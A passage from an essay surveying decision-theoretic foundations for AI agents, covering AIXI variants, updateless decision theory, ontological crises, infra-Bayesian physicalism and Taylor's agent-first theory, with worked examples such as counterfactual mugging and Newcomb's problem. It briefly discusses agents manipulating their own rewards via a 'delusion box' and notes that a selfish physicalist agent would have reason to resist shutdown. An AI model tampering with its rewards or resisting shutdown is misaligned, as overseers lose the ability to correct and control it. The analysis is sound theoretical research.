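Where these conditions hold, the delusion box is an objection to particular utility functions, not to histories in general. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy of this kind, in which the agent infers a model of its environment and calculates utility from it. He concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the model has to be accurate, but adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistakes a pistol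 for a hair dryer.

The calculation of u(h) began with U(w), so the result doesn't show that observations are more basic than the world. Conversely, if a description of the world includes everything the agent does and observes, any utility function over histories is already a utility function over worlds. We can't tell from the robot's choices which of the two its designer wrote down, or even which facts about the world its utility depends on. A robot that gives every world with a pasted photograph a utility of 0.2, whether or not the diamond is there, would make the same choices.

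### Histories that may stop

AIXI's utility is the sum of its rewards, the kind of utility that makes an agent use the delusion box. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), replace this sum with a much wider class of utility functions over histories. They then have to deal with programs that output a few percepts and run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI might give a history probability 0.5 and its possible continuations probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, leaving 0.1 unaccounted for.

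The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and its history stops. It can also be interpreted as ignorance, since some of the agent's hypotheses don't specify what comes next. In that case the missing 0.1 could belong to any continuation. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility under ignorance with the Choquet integral, which in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst continuation.

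They illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 at every step and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Each time it chooses 2, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step t counts for 1/2ᵗ of its face value. Always choosing 1 is worth

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always chooses 2 gets its reward at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, so if the missing probability is death, this policy is worth

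2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

and the agent should play safe.

If the missing probability is treated as ignorance, the agent should instead take the risk. The smallest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Always choosing 2 therefore guarantees at least as much as the safe policy at every step, plus an extra unit at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ. After discounting, the extra units add 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, for a total of 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe policy.

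The two interpretations of the missing probability, as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next, agree if the smallest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does. If every reward is negative, an agent that counts death as 0 will prefer to die. Wyeth and Hutter avoid building in this preference by letting a designer assign any utility to a history that stops. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of dying. But they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify expecting the worst, and suggest that a principled way of sharing out the missing probability might be better.

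A theory that starts from states avoids this difficulty, because "the agent is dead" can be part of a state. Wyeth and Hutter's finite histories can partly avoid it too. The woman who leaves her savings to a village school could assign a utility to a history that ends with her death, equal to the expected value of what the school does afterwards. But if missing probability represents only ignorance, every history goes on forever, and her death has to appear in it as further percepts.

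The theorem that a best policy exists requires utility to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can make only a small difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can claim a single prize at any step t, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should claim it at some point, but waiting one more step is always better. A robot that wants its camera to show a diamond forever also has a discontinuous utility function, because a single failure at any later step would spoil a perfect record. The theorem does not guarantee a best policy for this robot, though there may be one.

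### An agent outside its world

Wyeth and Hutter, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), examine a more basic complaint about AIXI, that it doesn't consider that it runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is running him. Percepts can change what AIXI does next, but nothing in the environment can change the rule by which it chooses. Physical damage or tampering can change that rule in a real machine, and AIXI doesn't consider this possibility.

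This assumption is close to the second condition on the diamond result, that the agent influences the world only through its actions. It fails when a thief reads the robot's program or when heat from the robot's processor sets off the alarm. The equivalence between the two kinds of utility is therefore exact for AIXI but only approximate for a real robot. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the robot's surroundings respond to its program or hardware, apart from its actions.

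An obvious repair is to let the same programs predict both the percepts and the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI. When the agent acts, programs that predicted the action gain weight, so its behaviour becomes evidence about the world, as it did for Jeffrey's agent playing against her twin. They show that this can interfere with learning. Even in the simplest environment they consider, where each percept repeats the agent's last action, 0 or 1, there is a sequence of actions for which the joint method never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action.

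No computer program could generate that sequence, and joint AIXI might never produce it, so the failure may not matter in practice. The failure also depends on the missing probability. If one rescales the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, the method eventually learns any environment without randomness, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether a similar result holds for random environments.

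Another difficulty for AIXI in representing itself is that it is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can contain an exact copy of it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California avoided this problem in 2015 with a "reflective" version. This agent uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines with access to such an oracle will do, and its hypotheses include machines that use the same kind of oracle. The agent and its environment are then equally hard to compute, and the agent can predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach and note that a program can approximate it. But the reflective agent still has unlimited time to think, so it is unclear how it would evaluate a chance to improve its own hardware.

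## Utility over the physical world when the description of it changes, 2009–2021

AIXI acts on its world from outside. In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, instead started with a description of the whole world, including the agent's own program. His theory is a strong version of a world-first foundation because its utility function covers everything that happens in a world, whether or not the agent observes it.

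In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) describes the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensor data, and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S at certain points and uses the result. If S returns "left" instead of "right" for some input, the rest of the world-program runs differently. The agent's preferences are about how the world-program runs from beginning to end, which Dai calls its execution history.

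The agent may not know which program its world is. Its designer therefore gives it a list of programs and a utility function U over their execution histories, E₁, E₂ and so on. For every output it could return, the agent estimates how likely each combination of histories would be. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

the sum of P(E₁, E₂, … if S returns Y) × U(E₁, E₂, …) over all combinations of histories.

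If what the agent wants in one program does not depend on what happens in the others, U becomes a weighted sum, and the weights work like probabilities of the worlds. Halving a world's weight and doubling its utilities would not change any of the agent's choices, so the weights are no easier to separate from values than Savage's probabilities.

Because the agent never revises the weights, people came to call the theory updateless decision theory. The agent can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, a program draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. After one red ball, it answers 4/9, as an ordinary Bayesian would, but without ruling out any order of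 drawing. Only the orders that begin with red produce the input "red", so the agent's output for that input affects the score only in those orders. Red comes next in 4/9 of them, and a logarithmic score is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true frequency.

Updating gives a different answer only if what S would do with some input matters in worlds where S never receives that input.

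### Paying after heads

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) had described such a case a few months earlier. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. Nesov's original sums were $100 and $10,000, but a smaller payment and a bigger prize make the conflict sharper.

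| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $1,000,000 | $499,995 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. Once the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the $10, an agent that updates on this result gives tails a probability of 0, compares −$10 with $0, and refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that both causal and evidential decision theorists refuse here, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. Jeffrey's agent was nice to her twin because her choice was evidence of what the twin would do. Here she already knows that the coin landed heads, so learning that she pays tells her only that she has lost $10.

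Dai's agent pays. Dai writes the problem as a short program in which Omega's prediction is a subroutine, and the agent works out how its output for "heads" affects that subroutine. If the prediction is right with probability q, paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × q × 1,000,000, and refusing is worth ½ × (1 − q) × 1,000,000. Paying is better whenever q is above 0.500005.

AIXI cannot even represent this problem, because after tails it has taken no action on which the million could depend.

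Dai's original rule chooses an output only for the input that has arrived, which causes trouble when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two robots run S with the inputs "1" and "2", and win a prize only if one turns left and the other turns right. Neither has a reason to turn left unless it knows what the other will do. In February 2010 Dai changed the rule so that the agent chooses a whole policy f, which gives an output for every input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the new rule as choosing the f with the highest

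EU(f) = the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all E,

where E is a combination of execution histories and M(f, E) is its probability if the agent adopts f. The agent then looks up what f prescribes for its input. Both robots run the same calculation, so they arrive at the same policy, such as "left for 1, right for 2".

Whether it is rational to pay remains controversial. According to LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most people say yes if Omega makes such offers regularly. This is not surprising, since a payer gets rich over many tosses. But it does not settle whether paying is rational when the offer is made only once, since a person who sees heads then loses $10 and gets nothing back.

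In another variant, Omega asks for $10 however the coin lands, then pays $1,000,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid after the other result. You are certain to gain $999,990 if you pay, and you get nothing if you refuse. But an evidential theorist can update on the coin's result and still pay, because paying after heads is evidence that she would have paid after tails. This variant is therefore a poor test of whether an agent should update on the result.

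The disagreement is over whether the tails world should still count once the agent knows that it isn't in it. In Dai's theory it does, because U covers both ways the program could run, and seeing heads does not change U. Someone who cares only about what actually happens will object that she is being asked to pay for something that could have happened but didn't. The best reply is that refusing makes an agent unstable. Before the toss, an artificial agent that would refuse after heads would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such self-modification as inherently risky. This gives a designer a good reason to build an agent that pays. It is less clear that it gives a person who made no commitment, and has already seen heads, a reason to pay.

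### Carrying utility to a new ontology

Dai left two problems open. The agent needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics, since it cannot work out everything its world-programs will do, and someone has to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The second problem is harder for a world-first theory, because the translation may have to be redone each time the agent finds a better description of the world.

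In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and have no sharp boundaries. Its utility function assigns a number to every arrangement of classical atoms but not to anything in the new theory. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world.

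One way to avoid this problem is to define utility only over percepts, as AIXI does, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because such an agent might manipulate its rewards, as the agents with the delusion box did, instead of changing its surroundings as its designers want.

He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. In each model, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the new state determines the probabilities of what the agent senses. The old and new models must have the same actions and sensor readings. To carry utility across, he looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then

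U_new(s) = the sum of φ(r | s) × U_old(r) over all old states r.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, which translates old states into new ones. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should lead to similar sensor readings. He measures how far a translated prediction q is from a model's own prediction p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

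D(p‖q) = the sum of p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)] over all results i,

which is 0 when the two are the same. A program then searches for the two maps that make the total divergence as small as possible.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it takes to be four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program found this translation:

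| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability of about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, so the agent goes to the right end, as one would expect.

This goal is easy because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the same map would give the five squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to the fourth square and consider the middle one about half as good, and it is not intuitively clear whether that is right. The translation also distorts the middle of the corridor. In the new model, stepping right from the third square leads to the fourth, but going through the old model and back gives the fourth square a probability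 of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.5, by de Blanc's figures.

De Blanc says his method is ad hoc, works only for models of this kind, and takes too much computation for large ones. It does not yet cover agents that get new sensors, or models with time steps of different lengths. A more basic difficulty is that the method compares only how states behave, and some states behave alike but differ greatly in value. Suppose both models contain a loyal friend and a perfect deceiver, who produce the same sensor readings whatever the agent does. A map that swaps the two fits as well as one that doesn't, so the search could give the deceiver the friend's utility, and nothing in the agent's experience would reveal the mistake.

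### Values that depend on a person's own model

John Wentworth (2020), an AI alignment researcher, argued in *The Pointers Problem* that the same difficulty affects any attempt to act on somebody else's values. He starts with a textbook agent that has a model of cause and effect and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables in its model are latent, which means the agent infers them instead of observing them, just as a person sees patterns of light and infers trees, cars and other people.

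Wentworth argues that human values mostly depend on such variables. They don't depend only on sense data, since a woman can want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, though she will never find out. But they aren't about particle positions either. People had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields, and the woman has no opinion about the molecules in her friend's body. Her utility function takes "my friend is happy" as its input, which is a variable in her own model of the world.

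Some of these variables correspond to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who wants real ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. It is unclear what a helper who knows that there are no ghosts should do for her. The problem is to find which things in the world, if any, the variables in her model refer to. Wentworth compares these variables to pointers, which in programming are values that record where something else is stored.

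Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds could avoid the problem, but they would miss anything the pictures left out. They would probably rank a world with a secret genocide as high as one without. If they ranked it low only when mass graves appeared in news photographs, an AI might conclude that they prefer genocides to go unreported. Asking them to rank the AI's actions instead is no better unless they can predict the effects. Some actions may not even fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted anyone's in the Middle Ages. Observing people's choices doesn't show how much they care about strangers whose lives they cannot affect, because none of their choices depends on it.

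A helper that uses the person's model will therefore repeat her mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that her utility function needs. Wentworth thinks that the better model will contain some of them. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to treat trees as a category. This is plausible for trees, and it explains why the problem rarely troubles people in practice. The argument is less helpful for loyalty or justice, because much of what people care about in those cases has no predictive use.

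The dilemma does limited damage to Savage's theory, because its states and consequences are the decision maker's own descriptions. A woman who has a settled view of the world and is choosing for herself never needs to translate them. She does need to if she stops believing in ghosts. De Blanc's method might then match "a ghost is in the attic" with "there is a draught in the attic", since she had been hearing a draught all along. But she wanted to make ghosts happy, and she never had that concern for draughts. She might drop the concern, or she might decide that what mattered was staying loyal to the dead, and her old utility function doesn't determine which.

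### Beliefs about physics and computations together

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a theory in which utility never needs to be translated from one ontology to another. The theory assigns value to the computations that the physical world carries out, instead of to physical states or observations. The list of possible computations can stay the same however much the description of physics changes.

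They object to starting from observations because it favours strange hypotheses. "If every pixel of my camera goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a program that predicts camera images, so AIXI, which favours short programs, gives it a fair amount of weight. But covering a camera with a towel should not change the laws of physics, and a physical theory would need a very long description to say that it does, because a camera is a complicated arrangement of matter. A fixed map from physics to the things an agent values, such as de Blanc's φ, brings the problem back, because once "paperclip" is a term in the hypothesis, a short addition can say that a constant of nature doubles when all the paperclips are red.

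The theory starts with a joint belief about physics and computations. Let Φ be the set of possible physical states of the universe, and let Γ be the set of "computational universes", each of which gives an output for every program under consideration. A program may output 0 in one computational universe and 1 in another. Only one computational universe can be mathematically correct, but the agent may not know which. A hypothesis connects the two sets. For example, a lamp might be on if the program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0. Different hypotheses can use different sets Φ, such as states of classical particles or of quantum fields, but they all share Γ.

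In infra-Bayesianism, a belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one (strictly, the probabilities in each may add up to less than 1). The agent does not consider any distribution in the set more likely than another, and it judges each policy by the worst expected loss that any of them gives. Such an agent would bet as most people do on Ellsberg's urn, because the worst case is that there are no black balls or no yellow ones, depending on the bet. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the theory is for learners that can't assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe can never assume this, because it is too small to contain a full description of the universe.

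The second step determines which programs the universe is running. If the universe isn't running a program, changing the program's output should make no difference to the lamp. Suppose the hypothesis is that the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and that the output is 1 and the lamp is on. Changing the output to 0 while leaving the lamp on gives a combination that the hypothesis excludes, so the universe is running the program. If the hypothesis is instead that the lamp is on whatever the output, that combination is allowed, and the program may not be running.

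Kosoy and Appel apply this test to all programs at once with the bridge transform. The transform adds to each possibility a set α of the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the physical universe is running that program. A distribution passes the test if α always contains the correct computational universe, and if replacing that universe with others in α, by any rule, produces only distributions that were in the original hypothesis. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives two examples of running "7 × 9", typing it into a calculator and arranging 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

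The answer can also be probabilistic. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that the program then has at most a 0.4 probability of not running.

This step requires sets of distributions. An agent already certain that the output is 1 would exclude "the output is 0" whatever the lamp did, so it would count every program whose output it knew as running. In a comment on the article, Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the test implies, more or less, that all programs are always running.

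The third step is a loss function, which works like a utility function with the sign reversed. The loss L(γ, α) depends on what programs output (γ) and on which of them the universe is running (α). To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its own program follows that policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. An agent that wants diamonds starts with a theory of physics that defines "diamond", such as classical chemistry. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. De Blanc's agent would have to find out whether a quantum universe carries out the computations of classical atoms, rather than look for atoms in quantum physics.

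This removes the need to translate utility each time physics changes. Ogren adds that it gives a simple meaning to the claim that two agents want the same thing, because their loss functions are defined over the same set even if they have different sensors. But someone still has to write the first definition. Kosoy and Appel say there is no single right definition of "diamond", and that the computations a hypothesis requires may not include the ones that define diamonds. If they don't, the agent will conclude its world has no diamonds, however much hard, transparent carbon it contains. For human values, they suggest a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. Writing that theory down would require solving much of Wentworth's problem.

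### More computation can never be worse

The most serious objection is that the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. However carefully an agent has examined the lamp, some finer detail of the world might still depend on the program's output. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it must always allow that more programs may be running than it knows of.

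Kosoy illustrates the consequence with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Each experience corresponds to a program. The middle column below gives invented losses for this agent if it dislikes red rooms so much that it would rather have no experience at all. For each case, the last column gives the highest loss among all cases in which at least the same programs are running.

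| Programs running | Intended loss | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Green only | 2 | 6 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Because the agent acts on the worst case, it is now indifferent between the red room and nothing. Kosoy and Appel prove that, whatever loss function the agent starts with, it behaves as if it had one in which running more programs never increases the loss. They call this the monotonicity principle.

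The destruction of everything the agent cares about is therefore the worst possible outcome. For a selfish agent, nothing can be worse than death, and an extra copy of itself can never make the outcome worse, however miserable the copy is. In the loss function that Kosoy and Appel suggest for selfish agents, only the copy that is best off counts. They also note that such an agent has a reason to resist being shut down.

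This counts heavily against the theory as an account of rational choice. A man with a terminal illness may prefer dying in his sleep to another month of agony, and someone may reasonably hope that a world containing nothing but torture never exists. These preferences can be complete and transitive, and they violate no axiom of Savage's or Jeffrey's. An agent-first theory of histories can easily represent them by giving a long and painful history less utility than one that ends sooner.

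Kosoy and Appel call the situation odd and suggest several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory would need a supplement for agents like us. Or a person who seems to prefer death may expect something to follow it, since nobody can be certain what death is like. This second response explains the preference by a belief about what follows death, so it gets the man with the illness wrong if he is confident that there is no afterlife and wants to die anyway. They also consider accepting the principle, and argue that it would seldom matter in practice because an AI that has to choose between the end of everything and something worse has already failed. That may reassure a designer, but it doesn't make the man's preference irrational. A year later Kosoy wrote that "every solution I know requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

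In April 2025 Ogren proposed a bridge transform he calls conservative. It keeps the possibilities allowed by the original transform in which as few programs as possible are running, along with the variations needed to make the result consistent. In the lamp example, the program now runs with a probability of 0.6, whereas the original transform allowed anything from 0.6 to 1. The agent in the coloured rooms can keep its intended losses and prefer nothing at all to the red room.

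The change also affects how an agent may make predictions. Ogren says that a physicalist agent will use rougher methods rather than simulate a suffering person in full detail, because the simulation would make the suffering real. Under the monotonicity principle, the agent would have no such reason to avoid the simulation, since running one more program could never count as a loss.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step in 2021 and warned that, with the conservative transform, a more detailed description of the world can overturn the agent's beliefs about which programs are running. With the original transform, more detail only narrows those beliefs down. Under the conservative one, an agent whose description leaves out the lamp will conclude that the program is not running, and will have to conclude the opposite when it learns about the lamp. Kosoy and Appel expected such reversals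 to interfere with learning in some way, but did not prove that they would. The reversals are also awkward for a theory intended to keep an agent's values steady when its description of the world improves, because an agent that cares about the program would find that it had been wrong about whether the thing it values exists.

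## A decision theory built on action and observation, 2020

Dai's theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism both start with a whole world and then require a way to find the agent in it. In 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed starting with the agent instead, taking it as given that an agent can observe, think and act. Everything else, including the laws of physics and the computer the agent runs on, is a conjecture that the agent might refute. She calls this view critical agentialism because it describes things from an agent's standpoint and loosely follows Karl Popper's critical rationalism, in which people learn by trying to refute their own conjectures.

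### Causes and laws as claims an agent could refute

The simplest conjectures have the form "if I take action A, I will observe O". If such a conjecture is false, the agent can find out by taking action A. But the agent can refute "I will take action A" at will by doing something else. Taylor concludes that no prediction of the agent's own action can be a law, even one that says the agent will do whatever some function returns, as long as the agent can compute that function before acting.

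The argument rules out a law that would hold whatever the agent tried to do, but an agent's predictions about her own actions can still be true. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws attention to "happy cases", in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. A woman who says she will write a book review tonight could prove herself wrong by going to bed, but she may well write it.

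Causal claims are also about what an agent could do. Someone who can strike a match can refute "if this match is struck, it will light at once" by striking it and seeing no flame, but someone whose hands are tied cannot. Taylor therefore defines causation by the agent's abilities, and notes that this resembles Judea Pearl's theory, which defines causes by what would change if someone intervened.

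She treats physics in the same way. An agent chooses a height and drops an object from it, and a camera prints the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre. If gravity is constant, an object dropped from 2,000 mm should be at about 1,951 mm after 100 milliseconds and 1,804 mm after 200. A printout that differs from the prediction, for any height the agent can choose, would refute only the claim that gravity is constant in this apparatus, to this precision.

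Taylor starts with the agent, defines consequences by what it could do and see, and builds physics out of claims about consequences. Most decision theorists work in the reverse order. They start with physics, use it to determine what would follow from each act, and define an agent as something that chooses acts for their consequences. Taylor's main reason for starting with the agent is that a theory is scientific only if somebody can refute it, and being able to refute it implies having a choice about what to do.

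The organizer of *$1000 USD prize circular dependency of counterfactuals*, an online contest about the meaning of "what would have happened", thinks refuting a theory requires less than Taylor does. On this view, it is enough to say "if I ran this experiment and got this result, the theory would be false". A determinist can accept that statement while denying that anyone could have run the experiment. Taylor replied that the two versions seem much the same, and that finding an experiment for which two theories predict different results involves making choices. The organizer's version is easier to apply to things that nobody can influence. "The earthquake caused the flood" makes sense even though no one can start an earthquake, but Taylor's definition covers it only if we imagine an agent who can.

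### "I effectively run on computer C"

None of this puts the agent inside the world it studies. AIXI has no hypothesis about the machine it runs on, but Taylor's agent can have one. Suppose that a computer C has a camera and a motor, and keeps a record of its inputs, outputs and internal states. The agent can use the record to check whether C follows a given program. It can also consider the hypothesis "I effectively run on computer C", which either of these discoveries would refute:

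- under some policy, the agent observes one thing at time t and C observes another;
- under some policy, the agent takes one action at time t and C takes another.

If neither could happen under any policy, the agent and C always observe and do the same things. Taylor uses the word "effectively" because there may be more to running on a computer than this. The agent can effectively run on several computers at once if they are exact copies with the same inputs.

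The hypothesis seems to allow a contradiction, because the agent could work out that C will turn left at step 1,000 and then turn right instead. Taylor answers that the agent would have to simulate 1,000 steps of C, and by the time it finished, C would already have acted. A faster computer elsewhere could finish in time and send the agent its prediction, but the message would be one of C's observations and could change what C does. Suppose C is programmed to turn the opposite way from whatever the message predicts. The faster computer can work out what C would do after either message, but neither message would be a correct prediction.

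The agent can believe both that its choice is open and that a deterministic machine will produce it, because it doesn't know the machine's output until it acts. Taylor similarly addresses the apparent conflict between saying that the agent causes a movement and saying that C causes it. If the agent rewires C in advance to turn left at step 1,000, that earlier decision causes the turn, and the agent's choice at step 1,000 has no influence. Otherwise, the choice at step 1,000 causes the turn.

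The weak point is the assumption that the agent can't know its action in advance. A program may be able to prove what it will do without running every step, just as a person can know she will take the larger of two sums of money before she reaches for it. Taylor acknowledges that her construction in a later model fails if the machine has to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could then run it and find out.

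### Five dollars or ten

Taylor's decision rule, subjective implication decision theory, tells the agent to work out what its beliefs imply about the reward for each action, and take the action with the highest reward. In the five-and-ten problem, a $5 bill and a $10 bill are on a table, the agent takes one, and its reward is the number of dollars it takes. If the agent believes it runs on C, it can reason as follows:

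- If I choose the ten, C chooses the ten.
- If C chooses the ten, its arm will soon be holding the ten.
- So if I choose the ten, my reward is 10.

The same reasoning gives a reward of 5 for the five, so the agent takes the ten.

Nobody disputes this answer, but other theories can have trouble reaching it when the agent knows its own program. Taylor points out that an evidential agent, which follows Jeffrey's formula, might be certain that it will take the five. Taking the ten then has an undefined expected value, as in Levi's objection to Jeffrey. A causal agent avoids that problem by imagining that it takes the ten even though its program and the laws of physics lead it to take the five. Taylor then supposes that a demon will destroy the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. The demon should make no difference, since nothing will violate them, but a causal agent may conclude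 that taking the ten would destroy the universe.

### The twin and the Predictor

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent believes it runs on computer C and that another computer, C′, has the same program and starting state. Both receive the same observations until they have acted. Each must cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. The agent gets 10 if C′ cooperates, plus 1 if C defects.

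| | C′ cooperates | C′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| C cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| C defects | 11 | 1 |

Whatever C′ does, C gets 1 more by defecting, so a causal theorist recommends defecting. But Taylor's agent believes that identical computers with identical inputs have identical outputs. It concludes that if it cooperates, both computers cooperate and it gets 10, and if it defects, both defect and it gets 1, so it cooperates.

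Newcomb's problem has two boxes. Box B contains $1,000. A Predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box A if it predicted that the agent would take only box A, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent is sure that the prediction is correct.

| | Box A is full | Box A is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box A | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

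The usual argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, and both boxes together always contain $1,000 more than box A alone. Taylor's agent instead reasons that it will have $1,000,000 if it takes only box A and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only box A. It could refute its belief about the Predictor, for example by taking only box A and finding it empty.

These answers are controversial. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticizes a theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that also recommends cooperating with a twin, and calls this advice "insane". The criticism is strongest when the twins are only similar people, because one could defect while the other cooperated. It is weaker for exact copies, because the agent could get 11 only if two identical machines with identical inputs did different things. A causal theorist can still reply that C's choice doesn't cause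 the choice of C′.

The rule's advice is also close to that of Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. Taylor originally listed that theory among those hers disagreed with, but she changed this after a reader asked what the difference was. She also says that her rule is ambiguous when the agent has only partial knowledge. If the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does, neither choice guarantees a particular sum. If the agent uses the probabilities of box A's contents given each choice, taking only box A is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. This is Jeffrey's formula, so although Taylor's theory explains why the agent's action and its twin's are correlated, it adds little to his as a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

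### Refusing Omega and paying a blackmailer

The rule gives less attractive advice when the agent has already learned something, as in counterfactual mugging. Taylor first has to change that problem, because Omega's accuracy connects what the agent does after heads with what happens after tails, and no agent could observe both. In her version, the predictor makes its prediction before the coin toss. An agent following the rule refuses to pay after heads, although it would have decided to pay if it had chosen before the toss. Taylor acknowledges the inconsistency and suspects the solution is to stop treating an agent as a single line of experiences through time, but she does not work this out.

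XOR blackmail produces the opposite mistake. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether she has them and can predict whether she would pay $1,000 if he sent a letter asking for it. He sends the letter if she has termites or would pay, but not both. She knows all this when the letter arrives.

Under Taylor's rule, she should pay. Given the letter, she has no termites and loses only $1,000 if she pays, while she has termites and loses $1,000,000 if she refuses. But paying doesn't get rid of termites. Suppose 5 per cent of houses have them. People who would refuse lose an average of 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000. People who would pay lose an average of 0.05 × $1,000,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $50,950, because they have termites just as often and also get a letter and pay $1,000 whenever they don't. A homeowner choosing a policy before any letter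 arrived would decide to refuse.

### Proofs that make themselves true

Another difficulty is that the rule's "if" is what logicians call a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. In this sense, "if Paris is in Spain, I am a millionaire" is true. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem proves that it will take the five. It can then also prove "if I take the ten, I will lose a million dollars", because it won't take the ten. It therefore takes the five, which makes its original conclusion correct.

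An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can get into this position without making a logical mistake. By Löb's theorem, a suitable logical system that can prove "if P is provable, P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "if I take the ten, I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P before any better proof about the ten, it will take the five, which makes P true. The agent can follow this reasoning about its own program, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Whether it takes the five then depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

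Taylor adopts a known remedy called "playing chicken with the universe", in which the agent takes any action it has proved it will not take. If it proved that it would not take the ten, it would take it, so it can't prove this if its reasoning is sound. But the remedy causes trouble in a problem called Troll Bridge, where a troll will blow up a bridge if inconsistency in the agent's logic leads it to cross. An agent that plays chicken can use Löb's theorem to prove that crossing would make the troll blow up the bridge, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge is actually safe. In the discussion of *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor concedes that Troll Bridge is a problem for the remedy and that her approach probably needs the remedy.

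### What the first-person view leaves out

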